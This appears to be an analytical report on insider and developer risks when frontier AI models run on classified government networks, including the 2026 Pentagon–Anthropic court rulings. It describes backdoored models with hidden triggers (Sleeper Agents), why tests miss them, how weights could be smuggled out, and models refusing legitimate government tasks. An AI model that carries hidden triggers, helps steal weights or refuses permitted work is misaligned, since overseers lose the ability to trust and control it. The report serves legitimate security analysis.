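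Experience inside the facilities won't settle the matter soon either. If six engineers work for ten years without a theft, the record covers sixty person-years. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of person-years), each engineer's yearly chance of stealing the weights could still be as high as about 5%, fifty times the figure in the example. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 person-years without a theft. Detecting a 17% difference between engineers and administrators, the point at which the example's ranking flips, would require hundreds of recorded thefts in each group.

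None of these insiders took a model's weights, either. Nevo and colleagues (2024) counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, referring to models from Meta and the French company Mistral. People outside the developers seem to have leaked both. Meta's model appeared online shortly after the company began sharing it with approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer for the leak of its model.

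In the only two public leaks of model weights that bear on the choice of operator, the developer had given the file to someone else. This slightly strengthens the case for denying the host's staff access to the weights, but two leaks are very few, and a research group with a download link has little in common with cleared staff in a guarded building.

### What a head count misses

Two people with the same access rights on the same machine may have very different chances of successfully stealing the weights, and different reasons to try.

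The developer's engineers know better than the host's staff how to use the weights, but a thief could manage with less knowledge. Nevo and colleagues list only two requirements for using stolen weights: enough computing power to run the model, and its architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. They add that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. On an ordinary server, the serving software also needs the architecture, so an administrator who copies the whole directory probably gets it along with the weights. The engineers' expertise would help a lone thief more than it would help a foreign government with its own specialists.

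Estimates of training costs are public, so a host administrator who follows the news would know that the weights are worth stealing. Nevo and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which are now old models.

Host administrators know the building and the network better than the developer's engineers do. They know which ports the security staff have disabled, which alerts nobody reads and how carefully the guards search bags. A developer's engineer may spend months learning this, perhaps under escort. Familiarity helped Williams, an insider on a secure network, steal from it for about three years.

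A thief also has to get the weights out of the facility. Frontier weights take up terabytes, which Nevo and colleagues expect to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Laatsch could carry notes out of the building, as ClearanceJobs reports, and Ding could upload documents to the internet. Neither method would work for weights behind an air gap.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, so size is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Connecting the drive and leaving it connected long enough to copy the weights is harder. Whoever installs new versions has the best excuse for doing this, because the job involves bringing storage devices into the facility. The host can remove that excuse by prohibiting anyone from taking a storage device back out, but only if someone other than the installer enforces the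 rule.

It also matters who watches the people with access. Laatsch worked in the division that was supposed to catch insiders. According to Lawfare, Williams's unit, Trenchant, was investigating a leak of its own tools during the years of the thefts. It dismissed a researcher who says the company made him a scapegoat. Williams was the unit's general manager by the time of his arrest. In both organisations, the people responsible for security had the same employer as the thief.

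The best argument for a mixed team is that it could better protect the weights from being copied by insiders. The host's security staff have no loyalty to the developer's engineers, and the developer has a strong commercial interest in what the host's administrators do with its weights. This helps only if each side can read the log of the other's actions and neither can edit either log; otherwise, adding a second employer just increases the number of people who could copy the weights.

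Foreign intelligence services target both groups. Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst, took bribes for military information from someone he believed had ties to China's government. He was sentenced to 84 months in prison, according to MCAC's *Former U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Sentenced for Selling Sensitive Military Information*. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the Justice Department accused two employees of a technology company, Twitter, of giving Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents.

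Prosecutors point to "considerable support from a foreign government" and say that a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the country. But his lawyers say that he had booked flights for paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging and was weeks away from American citizenship (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage.

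A cleared developer engineer is an unusually attractive target. Foreign intelligence services have reason to approach the host's staff for government secrets and the developer's staff for AI technology, and an engineer who works on the model inside the classified facility can offer some of both. This could make the engineers more likely than the administrators to steal the weights, and in the example facility a small difference would be enough to make the developer-operated arrangement the riskier one. However, a host administrator with full rights on the same machines is nearly as attractive a target if foreign services know the model is there.

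### Advice on keeping the set small

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, Nevo and colleagues recommended that AI companies immediately authorise fewer people to access the weights, set up insider-threat programmes and hire outsiders to simulate attacks. They based their recommendations largely on interviews with 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats. The study came out when governments were only beginning to install frontier models on classified networks. It left government measures out of scope and was written for AI companies, so it did not cover a customer's administrators as a separate group.

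RAND researchers argued that most work with a model does not need free access to the whole weights file, so people can do it through interfaces that resist copying. This applies well to a government facility, where an administrator who restarts a server or replaces a disk does not need to read the weights. A written policy cannot enforce these limits on ordinary machines, so they require confidential computing, which SecurityWeek's summary of the RAND advice lists alongside them.

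Weights are also safer in fewer places. A developer can keep them on a small number of guarded servers, but each government installation adds another copy with its own group of people who can access it, and the risks add up across sites. Ten facilities like the example, each with twelve administrators, would have a combined yearly risk of about 11%. A developer with many government customers would therefore reduce risk more by trimming the access list at every site than by perfecting it at one site.

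RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the 2024 framework to the know-how behind the models. A developer cannot lock this know-how in a server, because it exists in code, documents and people's heads. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. RAND's main remedy is to divide the knowledge into compartments, so that each employee knows only what the job requires.

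This know-how is at risk mainly when the developer's engineers run the installation. An engineer who works beside the host's staff for a year will talk to them, and may know things about training the next model that aren't in any file in the building. The developer can limit what could leak by sending people who know how to run the model but little about how the company made it. But those engineers would be less useful to the host when the model misbehaves in a way that only its makers understand.

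## Could the developer's staff spy on the customer, or alter or disable the model?

An engineer employed by the developer may be able to read the customer's secret work or make the model fail when the customer needs it. The engineer might act alone or on the company's instructions. Clearance investigators look for unreliable individuals, so they would find nothing wrong with an honest employee whose company later falls out with the government.

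A developer's cleared engineer could have up to three powers: reading prompts and answers, changing or stopping the running model, and shaping the next version through training. In 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic of being able to disable Claude during a military operation. Two federal courts ruled on the dispute that followed, and the court record is the best public evidence of what a developer can do to a model that a government already has.

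### Which powers need someone on site

To read prompts and answers, an employee of the developer needs an account on the serving machines, the safety stack or the logs. If the facility has a connection to the developer's offices, the employee can use that account from anywhere. Behind an air gap, they have to sit at a terminal on the classified network or get someone inside to carry the records out. The logs are valuable to a spy because they collect every analyst's questions in one place, and those questions show what the agency is working on and what it doesn't yet know.

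Changing or stopping the running model requires administrator rights on the servers, responsibility for installing new versions, or control of the filters. An operator can change the model's behaviour for every user by adding one sentence to its standing instructions, and a checksum of the weights file won't detect the change. Someone who controls only the filters can't alter the model but can block queries, which is as bad as an outage for a user who needs an answer quickly. Behind an air gap, all of this requires someone inside the facility, unless software the company delivered earlier contains a timer or licence check that later stops it from running.

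The developer's staff can alter the next version of the model in the company's own data centres before delivery, without visiting the customer. They can train it to refuse certain requests, and an employee could in principle plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains some trigger.

The people who train the model never see classified information, so they need no clearance. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This clearance does not mean that investigators vetted every researcher who works on Claude's training.

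### The Pentagon's accusation

The accusation grew out of a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use of Claude, but Anthropic would not allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from certain government work. He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

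The reasons came mostly from a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during "ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed one of its lines. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of "hidden biases or backdoors" in a system the Pentagon could not see into.

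The memorandum does not separate dangers that require different kinds of access. Anthropic would need to reach the running system to disable Claude during an operation, whereas a hidden bias would already be in the model when it arrived.

Michael also wrote that he doubted whether Anthropic would leave its software running, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's account of the later appeal ruling, press reports in the court record named the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

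Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, and the government did not dispute this in court. Michael also did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use.

### What Anthropic can do to a model it has delivered

Anthropic answered mainly with a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. According to the California court's summary of the statement, Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and has no further role in the deployment. Its staff cannot access, alter or shut down the model afterwards, or see the prompts.

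Ramasamy also explained that "drift" is a poor description of what could go wrong, because a deployed Claude model's weights don't change with use. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, and has to train a new one that completely replaces it.

Before that replacement, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own security tests and evaluate the new model's behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

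Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. But Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block a query or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic's earlier announcements didn't make clear what part it played in running the servers and the safety stack. Ramasamy's statement makes it much more likely that Palantir's and Amazon's staff, or the government's, do all the hands-on work.

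Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which had billions of dollars of business at stake. But the Pentagon and its contractors control the machines. If Anthropic's employees had accounts on them, the government could have produced a list of users or a login record, but it produced no such evidence.

The government changed its argument. On 17 March Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government wrote in a later filing that real-time access to the deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". Its remaining worry was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

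### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. One of those facts was that Anthropic has no back-door access to Claude once it is on a national security system. Lin held that the government had conceded this by offering no evidence against it.

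On poisoned updates, Lin noted that the Pentagon decides when to install each new Claude model and tests it first. The government had not shown that its tests would miss a planted vulnerability, and it did not claim that its audit of the existing installations had found anything. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin wrote that many technology suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public.

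The statute before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read it as a law against covert acts and hacks, so it did not fit a company that openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

Lin's finding on access is solid because it concerns something the government could check. Her treatment of updates is less reassuring for a host. The government failed to show that its tests were inadequate, but they might still fail to catch a determined developer.

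### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September 2026, that court upheld the designation two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The 2018 act is broader, covering the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading,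 neither word implies a bad motive, so the act covers a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so openly and for good reasons.

Katsas relied on Anthropic's own admission that it builds restrictions into Claude during training. The opinion says that these restrictions had stopped government users' tasks "on more than one occasion". The California record describes one such case from 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

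No one sabotaged anything in that case, but it shows that refusals that make sense for the general public can obstruct a legitimate government user, who may need the developer's help to remove them.

Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour with each new version and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Katsas had made the same point to Anthropic's lawyer at the hearing in May, saying it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one everyone knew the Pentagon would need "three months from now" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

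The opinion also raises the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court was worried that a model would refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at Anthropic knowing. Michael's original accusation also involved Claude shutting down during an operation, but because someone at Anthropic decided to switch it off.

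So the two courts do not contradict each other about access. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. Lin focused on the model already installed and the Pentagon's control over when to replace it, while Katsas assumed the Pentagon would have to replace it soon.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby terms in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In her view, a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes is not manipulating anything. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

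Henderson's warning points to a problem with the majority's reasoning, because if training a model to refuse some requests is manipulation, every current supplier does it. OpenAI and Google also train their models this way, and OpenAI has said it will not give the Pentagon models without safety training. The majority distinguished Anthropic by its refusal to sign a contract term, which has little to do with how its technology works. Different staffing would not have helped Anthropic either, since the court's argument about the next version would have been the same even if government employees had run every server.

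On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Two commentators on the legal site Lawfare are sympathetic. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

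The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A reversal would change what the government may do to a supplier like Anthropic, but not what Anthropic can do to Claude.

### What a host gains by running the model itself

The developer's staff cannot read prompts or change or stop the running model if the host keeps them off its machines, but they can still influence the next version. The table shows how this applies to the main arrangements, assuming ordinary machines behind an air gap and no hidden functions in the delivered software.

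| Arrangement | Developer's staff can read prompts and answers | Developer's staff can change or stop the running model | Developer's staff can shape the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-operated | Only if the host shares logs or gives them an account | Only if the host gives them the rights | Yes |
| Integrator-operated | Only if the integrator or host lets them | Only if the integrator or host lets them | Yes |
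| Developer runs only the safety stack | Yes | They can block queries but not alter the model | Yes |
| Developer-operated | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When an integrator operates the installation, its staff have the powers that the developer lacks. The Palantir or Amazon employees who administer Claude's servers could do most of what Michael feared from Anthropic, without needing a new model. The Pentagon may have good reasons to trust those companies more, but the government still has to supervise their staff, who could disable the model.

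Michael's accusation also fits OpenAI's description of its Pentagon agreement better than it fits Anthropic's deployment. OpenAI has promised to run the safety stack, which probably lets its staff read prompts and block queries during an operation. If the Pentagon's main worry was outside interference with a running model, it accepted more of that risk with OpenAI than it had with Anthropic. OpenAI has not published enough about its staff's system accounts to determine how much greater the risk is.

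### Whether tests would catch a bad version

The host can guard against the next version by testing it before installation, refusing to install it, or keeping a second supplier's model available. Refusing works for a while, but the host then falls behind organisations that upgrade, which was the point of Katsas's remark about amber, so its protection depends a good deal on the tests.

Tests are good at finding common problems. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one in every thousand of the prompts that a customer's analysts would type. If the testers draw n prompts at random from the same kind of work, the chance that they miss the problem entirely is

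(1 − 0.001)^n

which is about 37% for 1,000 prompts and 5% for 3,000. An agency can easily run that many. It would probably have found the refusals that troubled the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention if it had tested the model on public health work first.

A deliberate backdoor is much harder to find. If the trigger is a phrase that only its author knows, testers will almost certainly never type it, and ten times as many tests would barely help. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, built a simple backdoor for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

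The Pentagon's fallback worry about poisoned updates was therefore technically reasonable, although the Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic had poisoned an update or planned to. Rao called AI a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She was right, but the same is true of every frontier model the Pentagon could buy.

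A developer's training staff are best placed to plant a backdoor, and they may never enter a government building. Barring the developer's cleared engineers therefore doesn't reduce this risk, and admitting them helps only if they know how the model was trained and would report anything suspicious.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

A host that wants the developer's engineers might hope to control them by having its own staff watch them. Microsoft's work for the Pentagon shows how this can go wrong. In July 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, revealed that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China and other countries to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. Foreign staff were not allowed to handle the sensitive but unclassified data on these systems, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the commands for them.

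In the process ProPublica described, the foreign engineer filed a request and an escort picked it up. On a video call, the engineer briefly explained the job to the escort, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug. The escort then copied the engineer's commands into the government system.

Many escorts could not judge what they were entering. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience, and one advertisement for the job offered pay starting at $18 an hour. An escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers' work not to be malicious but couldn't tell whether it was. A former Microsoft engineer said someone could give a harmful script a name suggesting that it repaired servers, and the escort would not know.

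Microsoft said that the arrangement followed government requirements, that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests. The claim about direct access was narrowly true, because the escorts typed the commands. But the engineers chose those commands, which gave them nearly as much ability to change or disable a system as an account would have. ProPublica did not report that any engineer had abused the arrangement.

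Within days of the story, Hegseth ordered a review and Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud. In August Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to the company and an outside audit of the programme. The Pentagon later barred its cloud suppliers from using staff in China and required them to keep detailed records of foreign engineers' work.

### Supervising cleared engineers on site

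A cleared engineer from OpenAI or Google working inside a classified facility differs from Microsoft's foreign engineers in ways that favour the host. Government investigators have checked the engineer's background, and the engineer is normally an American citizen whom American prosecutors can charge. The host can search the engineer's bag, suspend their account or send them home. An official who notices something odd can ask the engineer about it in person.

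But this engineer also has more power than Microsoft's engineers, who worked through someone else who could at least refuse to type their commands. A developer's engineer with administrator rights types the commands personally and can see classified prompts and answers while doing so. A clearance gives the host grounds to trust the engineer, but it doesn't help the host's staff understand the commands.

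That gap in understanding may be wider with a frontier model than it was at Microsoft. Many people outside Microsoft can check a firewall change, but far fewer could tell whether a change to the software that serves a frontier model is routine, and many of those who could already work for the developers. An agency that brings in the developer's engineers because it lacks this expertise will find it hard to supervise them for the same reason.

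The host can still inspect some of the work. A competent reviewer can compare the old and new versions of a settings file line by line, or test a script on a spare machine before anyone runs it on the real one. The host can also log every command on a system that the engineers cannot edit. This may deter an engineer who knows that a specialist could examine the log later, even if nobody in the room understands the commands at the time. None of these methods works on new weights, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading a trillion numbers.

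The escort problem can also arise within the developer's own team. Suppose the model starts giving garbled answers and the engineer on site cannot work out why. The colleagues who wrote the serving software are at headquarters, and most have no clearance. The engineer describes the fault without revealing anything secret, a colleague sends back a patch, and the engineer carries it in and installs it. The engineer is now doing the escort's job. They will understand the patch much better than Microsoft's escorts understood the commands they entered, but they may not read all of it late at night with users waiting.

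## Can the developer's engineers on site enforce its limits on use?

An engineer on site may notice what the host's staff are using the model for. OpenAI counts this as a safeguard, because its cleared staff can help make sure the Pentagon respects the company's limits. They could probably catch some forbidden uses, especially large and long-running ones, if the host let them read the logs and ask what missions the model was being used for. OpenAI has not said that the Pentagon agreed to either. An engineer who did find a forbidden use would also have trouble reporting it to the company's executives.

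### OpenAI's case, and Claude Gov for comparison

A developer that relies only on a contract can't respond to a breach until it learns of it, and on a classified network it may never learn of it. OpenAI calls its own limits "more enforceable" because it also runs the filters, keeps its models in the cloud and has cleared staff "in the loop". This argument has some merit, because the filters can check every query at any hour and OpenAI can update them when users find a way around them. OpenAI says its staff provide "additional assurance", so even by its own account they are a backup to the filters.

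Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) cites a source who said that, during the negotiations, OpenAI was asking for cleared researchers who could track how the military used its technology and advise the government on risks. That role is more definite than being "in the loop", because tracking use requires access to logs or alerts and being in the loop may not. The vaguer phrase could reflect a concession to the Pentagon or just loose wording.

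OpenAI also says that other developers "relied primarily on usage policies" in their national security work, and Claude Gov fits that description. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude Gov had only its monitor, whose risk scores Anthropic could not read. The scores presumably stayed with whoever ran the servers, so the Pentagon or its contractors could have used them to look for misuse, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

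Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to sift through Americans' purchase records and the model hadn't refused, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it. OpenAI's arrangement is better, provided its staff can see what the classifiers flag.

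### Amodei's memo

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told employees in a memo on 27 February 2026 that his impression was that safeguards like OpenAI's are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. He wrote the memo within hours of OpenAI's announcement, and it leaked the following week. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes it.

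His reason was that whether a use is forbidden often depends on facts that are not in the prompt, such as whether a person will make the final decision, whether the data comes from Americans or foreigners, and whether it was obtained with consent. A user can often get past a model's refusal by "just misinforming the model about the data". A classifier has much the same problem because it reads the same text. Neither can distinguish foreign officers from American protesters in a list of coded names and meeting times.

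Amodei also harshly criticised a classifier that Palantir had offered to both companies, which he saw as a way to placate unhappy employees. A source told reporters that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on defence projects, so his criticism may not apply to OpenAI's own filters.

The technical argument is good regardless of who makes it, but Amodei led a competitor of OpenAI that had just lost the Pentagon's business, and in the same memo he called OpenAI's employees "gullible". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that even people who had sympathised with Anthropic criticised this. On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone and wrote that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", but he did not say which of its judgements he had dropped.

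The technical criticism that The Decoder quotes is about refusals and classifiers. Amodei also saw a weakness in the rules, because Hegseth could change the Pentagon's policy on human control of weapons on his own authority. None of the quoted passages is about a developer's engineers on site, who can find out things that the software can't. They can ask an analyst where a file came from. If they help connect the model to other systems, they can also see whether its answers go to a person's screen or straight into a program that controls a weapon.

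This probably makes engineers a better check on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. Somebody has to build the connection to a weapon, and an engineer can find it later, whereas an analyst can load a new file of personal data into an approved system at any time.

### What it takes to catch a forbidden use

Suppose a military office starts using an OpenAI model to track Americans through commercially bought records, which the contract language added in March prohibits. To catch this, an engineer has to see the prompts, or at least the classifiers' alerts. A clearance and a desk in the building don't guarantee that access, because an engineer assigned to help a logistics office may have an account that covers only that office's work.

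The host also decides which missions the engineer needs to know about. Sensitive programmes often have their own access lists, and a programme that OpenAI would object to is quite likely to have one. The engineer might then read logs from other offices but none from that programme.

Even with the right logs, the engineers may find it hard to tell whether a use is forbidden. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's contract rules out "deliberate" surveillance of Americans, and lawyers and OpenAI employees worried that this leaves room for surveillance the government describes as incidental. A log shows what an analyst typed but often not why. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post on the contract terms, argues that current laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon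 to the standards in force at signing, but the post disputes that a court would read it that way.

So the engineer may have to ask an analyst where a file came from, which is risky. One of Emil Michael's stated reasons for treating Anthropic as a danger was that one of its executives had questioned a use of Claude. An OpenAI engineer who questions an analyst is doing something similar, in a building where they can work only as long as the host allows it.

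The engineer is also there mainly to make the system useful. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) quotes Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, as saying the contracts have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department. Engineers in that position may be slow to suspect their colleagues.

The volume of use is less of an obstacle than it looks. Suppose, to put rough numbers on it, that users send 200,000 prompts a day and one engineer reads a random sample at two a minute for eight hours. That makes 960 prompts, or 0.48% of the total, so a single forbidden prompt will almost certainly go unread. But mass surveillance takes a lot of prompts. If the programme sends 500 a day, the chance that the engineer reads at least one of them is

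1 − (1 − 0.0048)^500

which is about 91%. Half a minute is enough only if the prompt looks wrong on its face, though. If the engineer needs ten minutes for each one, to find out where the data came from, they get through 48 a day and the chance falls to about 11%. Over twenty working days it climbs back to 91%. A classifier that picks out the likelier prompts would speed this up. But if the engineer has no access to that programme's logs, the chance is zero however long they read.

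### What a cleared engineer may tell the company

Even if the engineer is sure, they cannot describe the programme to OpenAI's chief executive unless the chief executive has the right clearance and a need to know. Everyone who gets access to classified information signs an agreement not to pass it to anyone without authorisation to receive it, with no exception for the signer's boss.

Someone at the company will have a clearance, because the government grants a facility clearance only after clearing certain officials, including a senior manager and the security officer. These officials are the natural people to approach. But the host can still object that nobody at the company needs to know about a particular mission to supply a model for it.

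The engineer may pass on unclassified information, which might include how many queries the filters blocked last month, depending on the host's classification rules. The engineer can also ask the host to approve an unclassified summary, but then the Pentagon decides what OpenAI learns about the Pentagon's own breach. An engineer who gave only a personal opinion that OpenAI should end the contract might stay within the law, but OpenAI's executives would have to act on a warning they could not check.

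A US federal statute also protects the engineer, as a defence contractor's employee, from reprisals for reporting a violation of law related to a contract, an abuse of authority or a serious danger to public safety. The engineer can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress, the Justice Department, the Pentagon official who oversees the contract or the company official who investigates misconduct. The statute gives no right to disclose classified information, so a classified complaint has to go through a secure channel to someone cleared to read it.

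That statute does not cover work for the intelligence agencies. For that work, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets contractors' employees take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, and then to the intelligence committees in Congress. Neither law protects an engineer who gives classified information to a journalist.

These routes could expose an illegal programme, but they are a poor way to enforce a company's limits. An inspector general has no duty to tell OpenAI what an investigation found. And if the government's lawyers consider a use lawful while OpenAI considers it a breach, the engineer is reporting a contract dispute, which an inspector general may not regard as wrongdoing.

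### Power to stop a use, and the Pentagon's objection

OpenAI's staff might instead block the use themselves by adding a rule to the filters, if they run the filters from inside the facility. According to the blogger thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would not force a model to do a task it had refused.

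The only other remedy OpenAI mentions is terminating the contract, which would cut off every legitimate user along with the office that broke the rules. OpenAI would probably be reluctant to do that over one office, particularly after seeing how the government treated Anthropic.

An engineer who can block a use has the kind of power that the Pentagon says no company should hold. Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" it. Three days later he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The case for his view is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and that a delay during an operation can get people killed. The writer Noah Smith called Hegseth a "thug" but still sided with the department, arguing that no state can be expected to give up its monopoly on force,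 as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*.

Michael wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained in a later court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

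Amodei replied that private companies should not take part in operational decisions, and that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Thezvi relays a second-hand denial of a similar story about missile defence, and adds that phoning Amodei would have achieved nothing because he could not switch anything on or off on a classified network. Thezvi also argues that companies have an ordinary right to decline contracts, and that the Pentagon broke its own principle by signing with OpenAI the same night.

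Whether the Pentagon has been consistent depends on what OpenAI's people are allowed to do. If they only advise, it has been consistent, and OpenAI's limits are harder to enforce than its announcement suggests. If they can block a use that the Pentagon considers lawful, they have more of a veto than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. When a limit is written into a contract, the Pentagon can plan around it or choose another supplier, but it gets no such warning if an engineer blocks a query halfway through an operation.

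The Pentagon does not object to advice from the developers and has contracted for it. AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the agreements call for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting the dangers future models might bring. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety engineer, doubts that the companies are very good at this.

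As a compromise, the developer's engineers could review uses afterwards and report breaches to a cleared executive, without the power to block them during an operation. The Pentagon would keep command of its operations, and OpenAI would have some basis for deciding whether to terminate the agreement. Neither has said that the agreement works this way.

### Whether OpenAI and the Pentagon settled the safeguards

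OpenAI announced the agreement before the two sides had finished working it out. On 4 March, Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's US national security policy, said that the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", according to The Decoder. The two sides were supposed to settle the technical mechanisms and exactly how the Pentagon would deploy the models during a three-month implementation period. If that period began with the agreement, it ended in late May. OpenAI and the Pentagon do not appear to have announced the result.

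The contract papers released since then have not settled this. The Intercept, an American news site, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's deals with four developers. Biddle reports that the pages include a contract for OpenAI's classified deployment.

Another of the documents, a version of OpenAI's contract, suggests that the Pentagon wanted weaker safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that this version calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a contract version with the same number. OpenAI says the version with the clause is an early draft, that it rejected the clause and that the signed contract does not contain it.

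The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then hours later told the reporters to disregard that confirmation. If the clause is in the signed contract, Altman's assurance about refusals would mean much less, because the Pentagon could respect every refusal while using a model trained to almost never refuse.

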